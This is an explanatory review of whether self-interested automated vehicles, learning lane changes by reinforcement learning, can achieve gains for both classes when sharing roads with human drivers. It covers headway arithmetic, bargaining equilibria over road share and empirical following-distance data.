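# Cooperation among self-interested learning vehicles in mixed traffic

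## Traffic shared by human and automated drivers: the terms of the question

Mixed-autonomy traffic is traffic in which automated vehicles (AVs), which steer, accelerate and brake by themselves, share the lanes with human-driven vehicles (HVs). Engineers expect this mixture to last for the foreseeable future, whatever the penetration rate (the share of vehicles that are AVs). The two classes may keep different distances from the vehicle ahead and change lanes for different reasons, so how they divide a motorway between them affects everyone's speed.

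In most earlier experiments, researchers programmed or trained AVs to improve traffic as a whole by raising the average speed of all vehicles, saving fuel or steadying the flow. The AVs often did worse themselves as a result. In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) ask whether all road users can still gain when each AV considers only its own speed and nobody coordinates them. They test this in a simulation, the ring-road experiment, in which AVs learn when to change lanes on a circular three-lane road of 1,000 metres.

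In theory, self-interested human-driven and automated vehicles can cooperate. Li, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Equilibrium modeling of mixed autonomy traffic flow based on game theory*, modeled the two classes as players who bargain over the width of the road. Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Sharing the Road*, had two language models bargain, one for each class, to see what happens without a formula for the payoffs.

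### Density, flow and capacity

Knoop and Hoogendoorn (2023), in *Traffic flow theory and modelling*, define density as the number of vehicles per unit length of road, and flow as the number that pass a fixed point per unit of time. Flow equals density times average speed, provided the average is taken over the vehicles on the road at one instant. Capacity is the largest flow that a road can reasonably carry. In *Variables*, a TU Delft course chapter, vehicles 100 metres apart give a density of 10 per kilometre, and one vehicle every four seconds gives a flow of 900 per hour. Traffic with that density and flow has an average speed of 90 km/h.

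Adding vehicles to a road raises the flow at first and then lowers it. Jin (2018), in *A kinematic wave theory of lane-changing traffic flow*, uses a simple version of this relation. Vehicles travel at 65 miles per hour (about 105 km/h) until there are 40 of them on each mile of lane. Beyond that they slow one another down, and at 240 per mile they stand still. His formula gives these values for one lane:

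| Density (vehicles per mile) | Speed (mph) | Flow (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65 | 1,300 |
| 40 | 65 | 2,600 |
| 80 | 26 | 2,080 |
| 140 | 9.3 | 1,300 |
| 240 | 0 | 0 |

Traffic at 20 vehicles per mile has the same flow as traffic at 140 per mile, but drivers in the denser traffic take seven times as long to make the same trip. Engineers call the curve of flow against density the fundamental diagram. Measurements scatter around this curve, partly because drivers differ and partly because speeds take time to adjust.

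At 20 vehicles per mile, every vehicle in this example already drives at full speed, so rearranging the vehicles cannot help anyone. A shared gain is possible only when traffic is dense enough for vehicles to slow each other down. On a ring road, no vehicle enters or leaves, so density is fixed and any rise in average speed also raises flow.

### Headways and lane changes

The falling part of the curve comes from car-following, in which drivers continually adjust their speed and distance to the vehicle in front. The main quantity in car-following is the time headway, the time gap a vehicle keeps behind the one ahead. Engineers usually measure it from rear bumper to rear bumper; the net headway leaves out the length of the following vehicle. Knoop and Hoogendoorn put the usual minimum at around 1.5 seconds on a dry road. Capacity is 3,600 seconds divided by the mean headway when every driver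 is following another. On one Dutch motorway that mean was 1.69 seconds, which gives roughly 2,130 vehicles an hour in each lane.

One of the first car-following rules, which Pipes published in 1953, has each driver keep a fixed distance plus a distance that grows with speed:

spacing = S₀ + T × speed

S₀ is the length of road that a stationary vehicle takes up, and T is a time in seconds. With S₀ at 6.7 metres and T at 1.15 seconds, this rule yields the congested side of Jin's diagram. At 80 vehicles per mile, each vehicle has about 20.1 metres of lane. Subtracting the 6.7 metres leaves 13.4 metres, which allows a speed of 11.6 metres per second, or 26 mph. If all the drivers accepted a shorter headway, with T at one second, traffic at the same density would move at 30 mph.

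A vehicle changing lanes takes up space in both lanes for a few seconds, because the followers in each must allow for it. Jin therefore counts it twice during the change. If vehicles spend a tenth of their total travel time changing lanes, the road behaves as though it held a tenth more vehicles, and its capacity falls by 9.1 per cent. That much lane changing is plausible just after two busy roads merge. For a 1,000-foot section at 60 mph, with 2.5 seconds per lane change, Jin calculates that vehicles spend 11 per cent of their travel time changing lanes. On an ordinary stretch of motorway, they would spend far less. Jin also notes that lane changes can help, since drivers who leave a slow lane for a fast one even out the two.

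Hou, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *On the quantification of the spatiotemporal impact of a single discretionary lane change*, used vehicle paths recorded in Japan to measure how a lane change disturbs the traffic behind it. In the lane entered, one lane change affected an average of 5.6 following vehicles over about 24 seconds, and together they lost 10.8 metres of progress. In the lane left behind, it affected 5.3 vehicles over about 25 seconds, and together they gained 4.7 metres. Vehicles in both lanes spent more time dangerously close to a collision. The net loss of about six metres across eleven vehicles is slight, and the method still mistakes some ordinary fluctuations for effects of the lane change. But the loss falls on other drivers, not the one who chose to change lanes, and such lane changes are frequent on a busy road.

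### Fully mixed traffic

Gains are measured here against fully mixed traffic, in which human-driven and automated vehicles share the same lanes throughout and travel at the same speed. Traffic theorists call this a one-pipe regime. In a two-pipe regime, each class of vehicle has its own part of the road and its own speed.

Chen, Li and Zhang (2024), in *Evidence and quantification of cooperation of driving agents in mixed traffic flow*, turn the definition into an equation for the common speed. Call the densities of the two classes ρ₁ and ρ₂ and their sum ρ. Let s₁₂ be the spacing that a vehicle of class 1 needs behind one of class 2 at a given speed, and likewise for the other pairings. If the vehicles line up in random order, a fraction ρ₂/ρ of the class-1 vehicles will have a class-2 vehicle in front of them. The common speed is the one at which all the required spacings exactly fill the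 road:

(ρ₁ρ₁s₁₁ + ρ₁ρ₂s₁₂ + ρ₂ρ₁s₂₁ + ρ₂ρ₂s₂₂) / ρ = 1

The four spacings can differ because of type sensitivity, which means that a vehicle keeps a different headway behind an AV than behind an HV. In the ring-road experiment, Chen and colleagues assume that an HV keeps at least 1.5 seconds behind any vehicle, while an AV keeps at least 1.25 seconds behind an HV and one second behind another AV. With equal numbers of AVs and HVs in random order, each pairing makes up a quarter of the cases, and the mean minimum headway is 1.31 seconds.

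No real motorway is quite like this, and in the study of recorded traffic Chen and colleagues call the fully mixed and fully separate states a theoretical idealisation. There they compute the common speed from the equation and check whether both classes drove faster. In the ring-road experiment, they compare results with a baseline run, which is the same simulation with the AVs' lane changes left to the simulator's built-in rules. They call this run fully mixed too, but it differs from the idealised state. Its vehicles keep changing lanes in search of speed, and the AVs have higher top speeds than the HVs, so the two classes need not share one speed or stay evenly spread. The overall pattern of speeds in the baseline run is close to what the equation predicts, but a gain over that run is primarily a gain over one particular set of lane-changing rules.

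### Equilibria, good and bad

Suppose two drivers share a crowded stretch of road, and each can either keep to a lane or weave from lane to lane. If both keep their lanes, both average 50 mph. If one weaves while the other stays put, the weaver gets 55 and the other, forced to brake, gets 40. If both weave, each gets 45. (The numbers are invented.)

Each driver goes faster by weaving, whatever the other does, at 55 mph rather than 50 if the other keeps to a lane and 45 rather than 40 if the other weaves. So both weave, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither can go faster by changing behaviour alone. Traffic engineers have had their own version since 1952, when Wardrop described a flow that *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) restates as one in which no driver can cut travel time by a unilateral change. Yet both drivers would travel at 50 mph if they both kept to their lanes.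 That change would be a Pareto improvement, meaning that it would make at least one party faster and neither slower. In mixed traffic, the parties are the two classes of vehicle, compared by their average speeds. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no Pareto improvement is possible, so the equilibrium in this game, known as the Prisoner's Dilemma, is not Pareto-efficient.

The game changes if the lone weaver gets 48 mph instead of 55, perhaps because the traffic is too dense for weaving to gain much, and the other speeds stay the same. Two lane-keepers then have no reason to deviate, so keeping lanes is an equilibrium. Weaving is also an equilibrium, because if both drivers are weaving, whoever stops first drops to 40 mph. In this game, which game theorists call a Stag Hunt, self-interested drivers can reach the better outcome of both keeping their lanes, but they aren't guaranteed to.

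In Chen and colleagues' bargaining model, when the two classes of vehicles could both gain by separating, separation and full mixing are both equilibria, but only the separated equilibria are Pareto-efficient. Collective rationality is the state in which self-interested classes settle into an arrangement that is better for both than fully mixed traffic.

Which of the two games drivers play seems to depend on the traffic. Simão and Wardil (2020), in *Social dilemma in traffic with heterogeneous drivers*, simulated drivers who overtake and drivers who never do. In some conditions, overtaking increased the road's capacity and shortened trips. But near the onset of congestion, when drivers seldom braked at random, overtaking hurt everyone, including the overtakers, because overtakers braked abruptly when they returned to their lane.

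*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) looks for dilemmas in 7,636 real lane changes, using data that the AV company Waymo collected in American cities. It estimates what each party stood to gain from yielding or pushing, and finds that the vehicle changing lanes faced a dilemma in about 4 per cent of cases and the vehicle behind it in the new lane in about 11 per cent. Most were Stag Hunts or Prisoner's Dilemmas. The paper warns of inaccuracies in the data and is offered mainly as a method, so the percentages are best read as a sign that such conflicts occur in a minority of lane changes.

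### How a vehicle learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program takes in a state (for an AV, its own lane and speed and those of nearby vehicles) and picks an action, such as moving left, moving right or staying in lane. It then gets a reward, a number that in the ring-road experiment rises with the AV's own speed. Training searches for the policy, the rule linking states to actions, that earns the highest total reward over time. Later rewards count for less in this total because a discount factor γ, slightly below one, shrinks them at every step.

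Q-learning, the method in the ring-road experiment, does this by estimating how good each action is in each state. The estimate Q(s, a) stands for the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions from then on. Once the program has acted, received a reward r and arrived in a new state s′, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

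The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the reward is speed in metres per second and γ is 0.9. If an AV is predicted to travel at 20 metres per second for ever, the estimated value of its position is 200. It moves left and its speed rises to 24, and the best estimate in its new position is 210. The revised value of moving left is therefore 24 + 0.9 × 210 = 213. With α at 0.1, the estimate for moving left rises by a tenth of the difference, from 200 to 201.3. Over thousands of such corrections the estimates improve, as long as the program sometimes tries actions that don't have the highest current estimate.

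A table of estimates is enough when there are few states. An AV that tracks every vehicle within 100 metres will almost never meet the same state twice, and no table could list every possible state. Chen and colleagues therefore use a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes the state as a list of numbers and returns one estimate for each action. Each correction adjusts the network's weights, so experience in one situation also changes the estimates for similar ones. The program trains the network on random samples of stored past steps, because consecutive steps are too similar for it to learn much from them.

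All this works best when the surroundings follow fixed rules. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes single-agent methods as treating other road users as part of the environment, with behaviour that is fixed, predefined or modelled separately. That assumption fails when several vehicles learn at once. An AV may learn that moving left is worthwhile because the left lane is empty, but when the other AVs learn the same, the lane fills up and the estimate becomes wrong. Stored experience becomes outdated for the same reason. In the ring-road experiment, all the AVs use one shared network, so every correction changes how all of them drive.

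Such learners may still settle into stable behavior. If they do, it means only that each has found a good response to how the others drive, which is roughly the condition for a Nash equilibrium. In the second version of the lane-keeping game, two learners could both end up at 45 mph, with neither having a reason of its own to try for 50.

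## Why separating the two kinds of vehicle can save road space

The number of vehicles and the length of the road are fixed, so any gain that self-interested classes make over fully mixed traffic has to come from the order in which vehicles follow one another. Some orders take up less road than others, depending on four headways: an HV behind an HV, an HV behind an AV, an AV behind an HV, and an AV behind an AV.

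### What a mixed pair costs

Write HA for the headway that an HV keeps behind an AV, AH for an AV behind an HV, and HH and AA for vehicles behind their own kind. *Freeway Lane Management Approach in Mixed Traffic Environment with Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) finds the mean headway of a lane by counting how often each pair occurs. If a share p of the vehicles are AVs and the order is random, a fraction p² of the pairs are an AV behind an AV, (1−p)² are an HV behind an HV, and each kind of mixed pair makes up p(1−p):

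mean headway in random order = p² AA + p(1−p)(HA + AH) + (1−p)² HH

If the two classes separate completely, every vehicle follows its own kind:

mean headway when separated = p AA + (1−p) HH

Now subtract the second line from the first. Since p − p² and (1−p) − (1−p)² are both equal to p(1−p), the extra headway in random order is

p(1−p) × [(HA + AH) − (HH + AA)]

Separation therefore saves road only if the two mixed pairs together need more headway than the two matched pairs.

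Chen and colleagues assume ring-road headways of 1.5 seconds for HH and HA, 1.25 for AH and 1.0 for AA, so the bracket comes to 0.25 seconds. The figures in the rest of this passage are calculated from those assumptions and are not results from the experiment. With equal numbers of AVs and HVs, separation reduces the mean headway by a quarter of the bracket, or 0.0625 seconds, from 1.3125 seconds to 1.25. This 4.8 per cent reduction would raise a lane's capacity from 2,743 vehicles an hour in random order to 2,880.

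| Penetration rate | Mean headway, random order (s) | Mean headway, separated (s) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.422 | 1.375 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 1.313 | 1.250 | 4.8% |
| 75% | 1.172 | 1.125 | 4.0% |

Separating the two kinds of vehicle saves the most road space when AVs make up about 55 per cent of traffic, and saves none when only one kind is on the road. The saving is modest compared with the effect of having more AVs. Raising their share from 50 to 75 per cent shortens the mean headway by 10.7 per cent even without separation.

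Whether separation saves road space depends on the headway AVs keep behind human-driven vehicles, as well as the headway they keep behind each other. *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2018) gives two models of a road's capacity. In the first, AVs keep the same short headway behind every vehicle. Then AH equals AA, HA equals HH, the bracket is zero, and the order of the vehicles makes no difference. In the second, AVs keep a short headway only behind other AVs and otherwise follow at the same distance as human drivers. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) uses the second model to study how AVs might rearrange the traffic so that they follow one another. With equal numbers of AVs and human-driven vehicles, and headways of 1.0 second between AVs and 1.5 seconds otherwise, this would save 9.1 per cent of the road space.

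The ring-road values lie halfway between these two models. All of the saving comes from the extra quarter of a second that an AV keeps behind an HV. *Signal Timing Optimization for Mixed Connected Automated Traffic* (2025) describes a plausible reason for this extra gap in the case of AVs that exchange data by radio. Each AV receives the spacing, speed and acceleration of several AVs ahead, so it has early warning of their braking and can follow closely. An HV in between interrupts this flow of data.

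The behaviour of human drivers matters just as much. If they felt safe behind AVs and followed them at 1.2 seconds instead of 1.5, the two mixed pairs would need 2.45 seconds and the two matched pairs 2.5, so separation would waste road space. With the other three headways unchanged, separation saves space only if HVs follow AVs at more than 1.25 seconds. The case for separation therefore depends on how closely real vehicles follow one another, which has to be measured and cannot be settled by arguments about incentives.

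The two kinds of vehicle can also be separated within a single lane. On a ring road, each string of AVs creates one place where an AV follows an HV and one where an HV follows an AV, so each string adds one bracket, or 0.25 seconds, to the total headway. If 20 AVs and 20 HVs alternate in one lane, there are 20 strings and the total is 55 seconds. In random order, there are about ten strings and the total is about 52.5 seconds. If all the AVs form one platoon, the total is 50.25 seconds, almost as low as the 50 seconds that two separate lanes would need.

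### Bargaining over the width of the road

In a single lane, all vehicles have to drive at the same speed and share the benefit of being arranged in a better order. If the two kinds of vehicle use different parts of the road, one kind can drive faster than the other, and the division of road space between them matters.

Traffic theorists had studied this division before AVs were involved. Chen and colleagues trace it to Carlos Daganzo, who in 2002 modelled lane choice by aggressive "rabbits" and timid "slugs". In 2008 Logghe and Immers assumed that trucks considerately use as few lanes as they can without losing speed, leaving the rest to cars. Li and colleagues instead let the two classes bargain, each for its own benefit.

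Call the HVs class 1 and the AVs class 2, with densities ρ₁ and ρ₂ that neither can change. Each class bids for a fraction of the road's width, w₁ or w₂, and its payoff is its speed:

- If w₁ + w₂ ≤ 1, the bids fit on the road. Each class drives on its own part, at speed uᵢ(ρᵢ/wᵢ).
- If w₁ + w₂ > 1, the bids clash. The classes mix, and both drive at the common speed u*.

The function uᵢ gives the speed of class i at a given density when no other class shares the road. The density is ρᵢ/wᵢ because confining vehicles to half the width, for example, doubles their density. The common speed u* is the one-pipe speed described earlier. When the bids fit within the road's width, traffic forms a two-pipe regime.

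Before it accepts a separate part of the road, a class will want to know how much width it needs to avoid losing speed. This is its minimum road share:

wᵢ* = ρᵢ × sᵢᵢ

Here sᵢᵢ is the length of road that a vehicle of class i needs behind one of its own kind at speed u*. (Chen and colleagues write the same quantity as ρᵢ divided by the density at which class i alone would travel at u*.) What remains after both classes have their minimum is the cooperation surplus:

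s = 1 − w₁* − w₂*

The surplus split factor λ, a number between 0 and 1, describes who gets it:

w₁ = w₁* + λs  and  w₂ = w₂* + (1 − λ)s

This example again has equal numbers of AVs and HVs with the ring-road headways, and it ignores vehicle length. In fully mixed traffic, the average vehicle takes up 1.3125 seconds of road. HVs are half the traffic and need 1.5 seconds each behind their own kind, so their minimum road share is 0.75/1.3125, or 57.1 per cent. AVs need 1 second each behind their own kind, so their minimum share is 0.5/1.3125, or 38.1 per cent. The surplus is the remaining 4.8 per cent, the same figure as before.

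If the HVs get all of the surplus road space (λ = 1), they drive 8.3 per cent faster than in fully mixed traffic and the AVs' speed doesn't change. If the AVs get all of it (λ = 0), they drive 12.5 per cent faster and the HVs' speed doesn't change. At λ = 0.6 both classes drive 5 per cent faster. An even split of the surplus doesn't give equal gains in speed, because the same strip of road helps a class more if its minimum share is small. The theory doesn't determine λ, but Chen and colleagues later estimated it from simulated and recorded traffic.

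### Why separation is efficient when there is a surplus

If the two minimum road shares add up to at most 1, the classes can divide the whole width so that each gets at least its minimum. A class with exactly its minimum drives at u*, the speed of fully mixed traffic. A class with more than its minimum is less dense and, in congested traffic, drives faster. So neither class is slower than in fully mixed traffic, and if the minimum shares add up to less than 1, at least one class is faster.

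The separated state is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no change can speed up one class without slowing the other. Going back to full mixing would slow both classes to u*. Because the whole width is in use, moving the dividing line to speed up one class would take room from the other and slow it down.

It is also a Nash equilibrium. If either class raises its bid, the bids clash and that class's speed falls to u*, or stays at u* if it was already getting only that minimum. If a class lowers its bid, it gets a narrower, more crowded part of the road.

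When the minimum road shares add up to more than 1, any division of the road leaves at least one class with less than its minimum. That class would do better to bid too much and force the traffic to mix. Full mixing is then the only equilibrium, and it is efficient because every separated arrangement slows at least one class. If the minimum shares add up to exactly 1, separating and mixing give the same speeds.

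### Does heavy congestion favour mixing?

The game and the headway calculation have the same condition at their core. Substituting the equation for the common speed into the definition of the surplus gives

s = (ρ₁ρ₂/ρ) × [(s₁₂ + s₂₁) − (s₁₁ + s₂₂)]

where ρ is the total density and s₁₂ is the spacing of an HV behind an AV. This is the earlier bracket, in metres instead of seconds.

To fit the game to the ring-road experiment, Chen and colleagues describe type sensitivity with four scaling parameters. They are 1 and 1 for an HV behind an HV and behind an AV, 0.8 for an AV behind an HV, and 1 for an AV behind an AV. A value of 0.8 means that an AV behind an HV reaches a given speed only at 80 per cent of the usual density, so it needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the spacing. Everything else in the bracket cancels, which leaves a short formula:

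surplus = 0.25 × (HV share of the traffic) × (minimum road share of the AVs)

With half the vehicles HVs and headways alone setting the densities, this is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.381, or 4.8 per cent once more.

Every factor in the formula is positive whenever both classes are present, so the formula gives a surplus at every congested density. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' reason for leaving fully congested traffic out of their experiment. They write that its efficient equilibria are more likely to be one-pipe, and cite the 2022 model. That model uses a single speed function for both classes, scaled for each pairing, and the sign of its surplus also depends only on the four scaling parameters. If these stay constant, more congestion can't turn a surplus into a deficit.

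A better reason to expect little from separation in a jam is the length of the vehicles. A stationary AV takes up as much road behind an HV as behind another AV, because only the part of the spacing that grows with speed depends on which kind of vehicle is in front. The car-following rule given earlier, which allows each vehicle 6.7 metres plus its headway multiplied by its speed, shows the effect. The next table applies this rule to equal numbers of AVs and HVs with the ring-road headways, and splits the surplus so that both classes drive at the same speed.

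| Density (vehicles per mile of lane) | Fully mixed (mph) | Separated (mph) | Cooperation surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 57.1 | 60.0 | 4.0% |
| 80 | 22.9 | 24.0 | 3.2% |
| 140 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 2.0% |
| 200 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.8% |

Separation still raises speed by 5 per cent at each density, but in heavy traffic that is a fraction of a mile per hour. The surplus shrinks towards zero without becoming negative. With a constant scaling parameter of 0.8, it would grow to 5.9 per cent at a standstill, because every stationary AV behind an HV would still leave a quarter more road than it needs. The constant parameter is therefore a workable approximation for moving traffic but not for a jam. Chen and colleagues' decision to leave out full congestion is sensible in practice, since any small disturbance could cancel a gain of 0.1 mph, but it doesn't follow from their own formula.

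### A surplus that nobody uses

Even with a surplus, full mixing remains an equilibrium. In the example with equal numbers, suppose the HVs bid for 70 per cent of the road and the AVs for 50. The bids add up to more than the whole road, so everyone drives at u*. The AVs could resolve the conflict by cutting their bid to 30 per cent, but they would slow down because they need 38.1 per cent. The HVs could cut theirs to 50 per cent, but they need 57.1, so neither class gains by cutting its bid alone. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a positive surplus as necessary but not sufficient for collective rationality.

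Perfectly rational players might still avoid a clash. The AVs would never benefit from accepting less than 38.1 per cent of the road, so the HVs gain nothing by bidding for more than 61.9 per cent. If the HVs bid slightly over their minimum instead, they lose nothing when the bids clash and drive faster when they don't. The same applies to the AVs. This reasoning rules out the highest bids, but only if each class knows the other's minimum road share. Even then, the bids clash if both classes claim the whole surplus.

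Zhou and colleagues explored how such a dispute might go by having two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google language model, negotiate. They had five rounds to make claims that together fitted on the road, and each round of delay cut the value of their shares by a tenth. If they failed, each class got a share in proportion to its density. Agreeing on that division in the first round would have been worth about 50% more to both than failing to agree. Yet when both were instructed to get as much road as possible, they agreed in only 43 of 135 trials, and in one of 15 when the densities were equal.

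In one failed negotiation, the AV side cut its claim from 85 to 65 per cent of the road while the HV side raised its own from 30 to 50, so the total stayed at 115 per cent. The AV side's final claim was below the 78 per cent it was due if the talks failed. Such poor bargaining limits how far the results apply to the rational players of the 2022 game. The payoffs also differed, because the negotiators wanted road share rather than speed, and a failure to agree never led to mixed traffic. But the trials show that two sides can fail to agree even when both would benefit from agreement. When both sides were instructed to be fair, they agreed in 134 of 135 trials, though about a quarter of those agreements left a fifth of the road or more unclaimed.

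### From two players to a road full of drivers

The model only covers deviations by a whole class, but real drivers choose individually. Suppose both classes have the same top speed, and the HVs have taken the whole surplus and drive 8.3 per cent faster than the AVs' u*. Any single AV would then do better in the HVs' part of the road, and nothing in the game prevents it from moving there. If drivers move whenever another part of the road is faster, the speeds will become equal, which in this example is only possible at λ = 0.6.

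Even that split isn't secure, because drivers have no reason to stay with their own kind when both parts of the road move at the same speed. An HV that strays into a line of AVs makes the AV behind it leave an extra quarter-second gap, which delays the AVs that follow but not the HV. Drivers who look only at the speed of each lane could therefore mix again without intending to. Whether learning vehicles avoid this depends on what they observe and how far ahead they look, and the bargaining game doesn't model either.

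The game also assumes that the road's width can be divided in any proportion. On the three-lane ring road, with equal numbers of HVs and AVs and the same headways, the HVs need at least 1.71 lanes and the AVs 1.14. If each class must have whole lanes, both need two, which is one more lane than the road has. Whole lanes also fail at a penetration rate of 25 per cent, where the HVs need 2.37 lanes and the AVs 0.53. Of these three rates, only 75 per cent works, with the HVs needing 0.96 lanes and the AVs 1.92. In the study of recorded traffic, Chen and colleagues therefore treat road share as a measure of how efficiently a class uses the road, which need not match the number of lanes it occupies. A class can raise its road share by forming platoons in lanes that both classes use.

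Lastly, the model's players bid once and traffic reaches equilibrium instantly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a one-shot model has no physical vehicles in it and can't show how interactions develop over time. Real vehicles have to change lanes to sort themselves, which also takes up road space. Under Jin's rule, which counts a vehicle twice while it changes lanes, a 5 per cent gain disappears if sorting makes vehicles spend an extra 5 per cent of their travel time changing lanes. At 2.5 seconds per change, that is one extra lane change per vehicle every 50 seconds. Sorting would easily save more road space than it uses if vehicles sorted once and stayed sorted, but might not if they had to keep re-sorting.

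### Policies for speed and lanes

To solve the problem of the two equilibria, Li and colleagues propose a speed policy that they show guarantees the traffic reaches a Pareto-efficient equilibrium in every regime. To guarantee this, a policy has to rule out full mixing whenever there is a surplus and allow it whenever there isn't. The project report behind the paper, *Design Autonomous Vehicle Behaviors in Heterogeneous Traffic Flow* (2022), includes the same speed policy and adds some evidence on the model's assumptions.

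The need for such a policy limits what can be claimed for self-interest alone. In *Collective rationality from self-interested agents in mixed autonomy traffic*, a summary of a talk, Li says that under mild conditions the two classes "can always reach" efficient equilibria. The proof above shows that such equilibria exist, but not that drivers will end up in one. If a policy takes them there, someone has had to design and impose it.

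Li and colleagues' other example is a lane policy under which mixed traffic may behave counterintuitively even though everyone is rational. Similar surprises have long been known in route choice. *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State* (2019) describes work on the price of anarchy in road networks with AVs. The price of anarchy measures how far the result of drivers acting in their own interest is from the best result a planner could achieve by routing every vehicle.

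A calculation using the ring-road headways, separate from Li and colleagues' example, shows how a lane policy can backfire. Suppose half the vehicles are AVs and one of the three lanes is reserved for them. If the AVs have to stay in it, they get a third of the road, which is less than their minimum share of 38.1 per cent. They drive 12.5 per cent slower than in fully mixed traffic, while the HVs, with two lanes to themselves, drive 16.7 per cent faster. But if AVs may use all three lanes and only the HVs are restricted, about 84 per cent of the AVs will choose the reserved lane and the rest will mix with the HVs, at which point all three lanes move at the same speed. Both classes are then 3.6 per cent faster than in fully mixed traffic.

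## Whether automated vehicles follow one another more closely in practice

The gains calculated so far depend on four headways that Chen and colleagues had to assume, for lack of data on AVs with current technology. Rearranging the headway condition shows which measurements would settle the matter. Separation saves road space only if

AH − AA > HH − HA

The left side is how much more closely an AV follows another AV than it follows an HV, which is 0.25 seconds in the ring-road experiment. The right side is how much more closely people follow an AV than they follow each other, which is zero in the same experiment.

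### Radar and radio

Most car models on the market offer adaptive cruise control (ACC), which measures the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead and keeps a time gap (a net headway) that the driver selects. ACC relies on its own sensors, usually a radar, which can't detect whether a person or a computer is driving the car in front. An ACC car therefore keeps the same time gap behind an AV as behind an HV, so AH equals AA.

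Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds a radio link to the vehicle ahead. An ACC car can react to braking only after its sensors detect that the car in front has slowed. If the vehicle ahead has a transmitter, a CACC car gets earlier warning and can safely keep a shorter gap. *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) applies this logic in its traffic model, where an AV without a working link keeps the same headway whether it follows an AV or an HV.

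An automated vehicle can follow a car closely if that car broadcasts its braking, whether a person or a computer is driving it. If human-driven cars also had transmitters, much of the reason for separating the two classes of vehicle would disappear.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested the ACC on seven 2018 models from two manufacturers by driving them more than 1,200 miles behind other cars. They fitted the gaps with a version of Pipes's rule, in which the gap is a fixed distance plus T times the speed. T was between 0.54 and 1.13 seconds at the shortest setting and between 1.73 and 2.05 at the longest. The fixed distance was 5 to 15 metres, so at 55 mph the fitted rules give time gaps of 1.0 to 1.3 seconds at the shortest setting and 2.0 to 2.5 at the longest. The driver's choice of setting changes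 the gap by far more than the quarter of a second on which the ring-road surplus depends.

In everyday use, ACC seems to lengthen headways. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews two field studies that found this, one with 20 Volkswagen Passats over six months and one with eight people driving four ACC models.

The evidence for CACC is encouraging but limited. In a 2010 test reviewed by Korbmacher and colleagues, with two linked cars on the road and three on a test ground, the time gap fell to 0.6 seconds, from the 1.1 to 2.2 seconds usual for ACC. Another group later ran two real cars with a gap of 0.1 seconds under controlled conditions. The one-second gap that Chen and colleagues assume between AVs is cautious by comparison. But these were prototypes, and in 2019 Gunter and colleagues noted that no car on sale had such a link.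 In 2025 Korbmacher and colleagues still considered widespread use in the near future uncertain, because it would require substantial changes to infrastructure and regulation.

Cars from one robotaxi fleet could easily share data, but the processed data from Lyft's self-driving cars has no cases of one automated vehicle following another, the pairing that matters most here. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, published recordings from 20 cars that drove a fixed route in Palo Alto, California, for four months, and researchers have extracted tens of thousands of car-following episodes from them. *Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors* (2025) lists only three pairings in the processed data: a human-driven vehicle behind an automated one, a human-driven vehicle behind another human-driven one, and an automated vehicle behind a human-driven one.

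The Lyft recordings suggest that AVs leave larger gaps when following HVs. *FollowNet* (2023), a comparison of five car-following datasets, finds the largest time gaps in Lyft's and attributes them to the automated cars. City streets may account for much of this. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (Leungbootnak, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the most common headway was 2.34 seconds in recordings by Waymo's AVs and 2.28 seconds in an American dataset with only human drivers, compared with about 0.9 seconds on German motorways. None of the five datasets in that paper covers AVs and HVs together on a free-flowing motorway, so they can't be used to check the ring-road values directly.

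### People behind automated vehicles

Headways between human drivers are much better documented. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports a mean headway of 1.42 seconds for car-following on highways, close to the 1.5 seconds in the ring-road experiment.

The largest comparison of how people follow AVs and HVs also uses the Lyft recordings. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset*, extracted 29,449 cases of a person following an AV and 42,892 of a person following an HV. They estimated the time gap in each case with a standard car-following model. The mean gap was 1.34 seconds behind an AV and 1.51 seconds behind an HV, so people followed AVs 11 per cent more closely. Their gaps also varied less behind AVs.

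With samples this large, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the two groups drove in different conditions. People behind AVs spent 55 per cent of the time following at a steady speed, compared with 47 per cent for people behind HVs, and they spent less time accelerating freely. All the AVs came from one company, Lyft, and drove one route, so the result may reflect Lyft's driving style rather than automation in general.

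Smaller studies disagree. Li, Jiao and colleagues describe two analyses of Waymo data, from which earlier researchers had extracted only 274 cases of a person driving behind an AV. One analysis found shorter headways behind AVs, while the other found no significant difference except smaller spacing in congestion. Li, Jiao and colleagues report that the first analysis also found steadier driving behind AVs, but *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that it found less steady driving. Alhuraish and colleagues themselves found that people cut in closer ahead of Waymo's cars than ahead of HVs, which suggests that drivers treat AVs differently, though cutting in is not the same as following.

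One possible reason for the disagreement is that people can't always tell when they are behind an AV. Chung and colleagues describe a field experiment in which drivers changed their behaviour only when they could recognise the AV by sight. In another, 18 drivers kept shorter headways around AVs and accepted smaller gaps. Lyft's cars were easy to recognise because they carried a spinning laser scanner on the roof. People might not change their headways behind a private AV that looks like any other car, in which case HA equals HH and the right side of the condition is zero.

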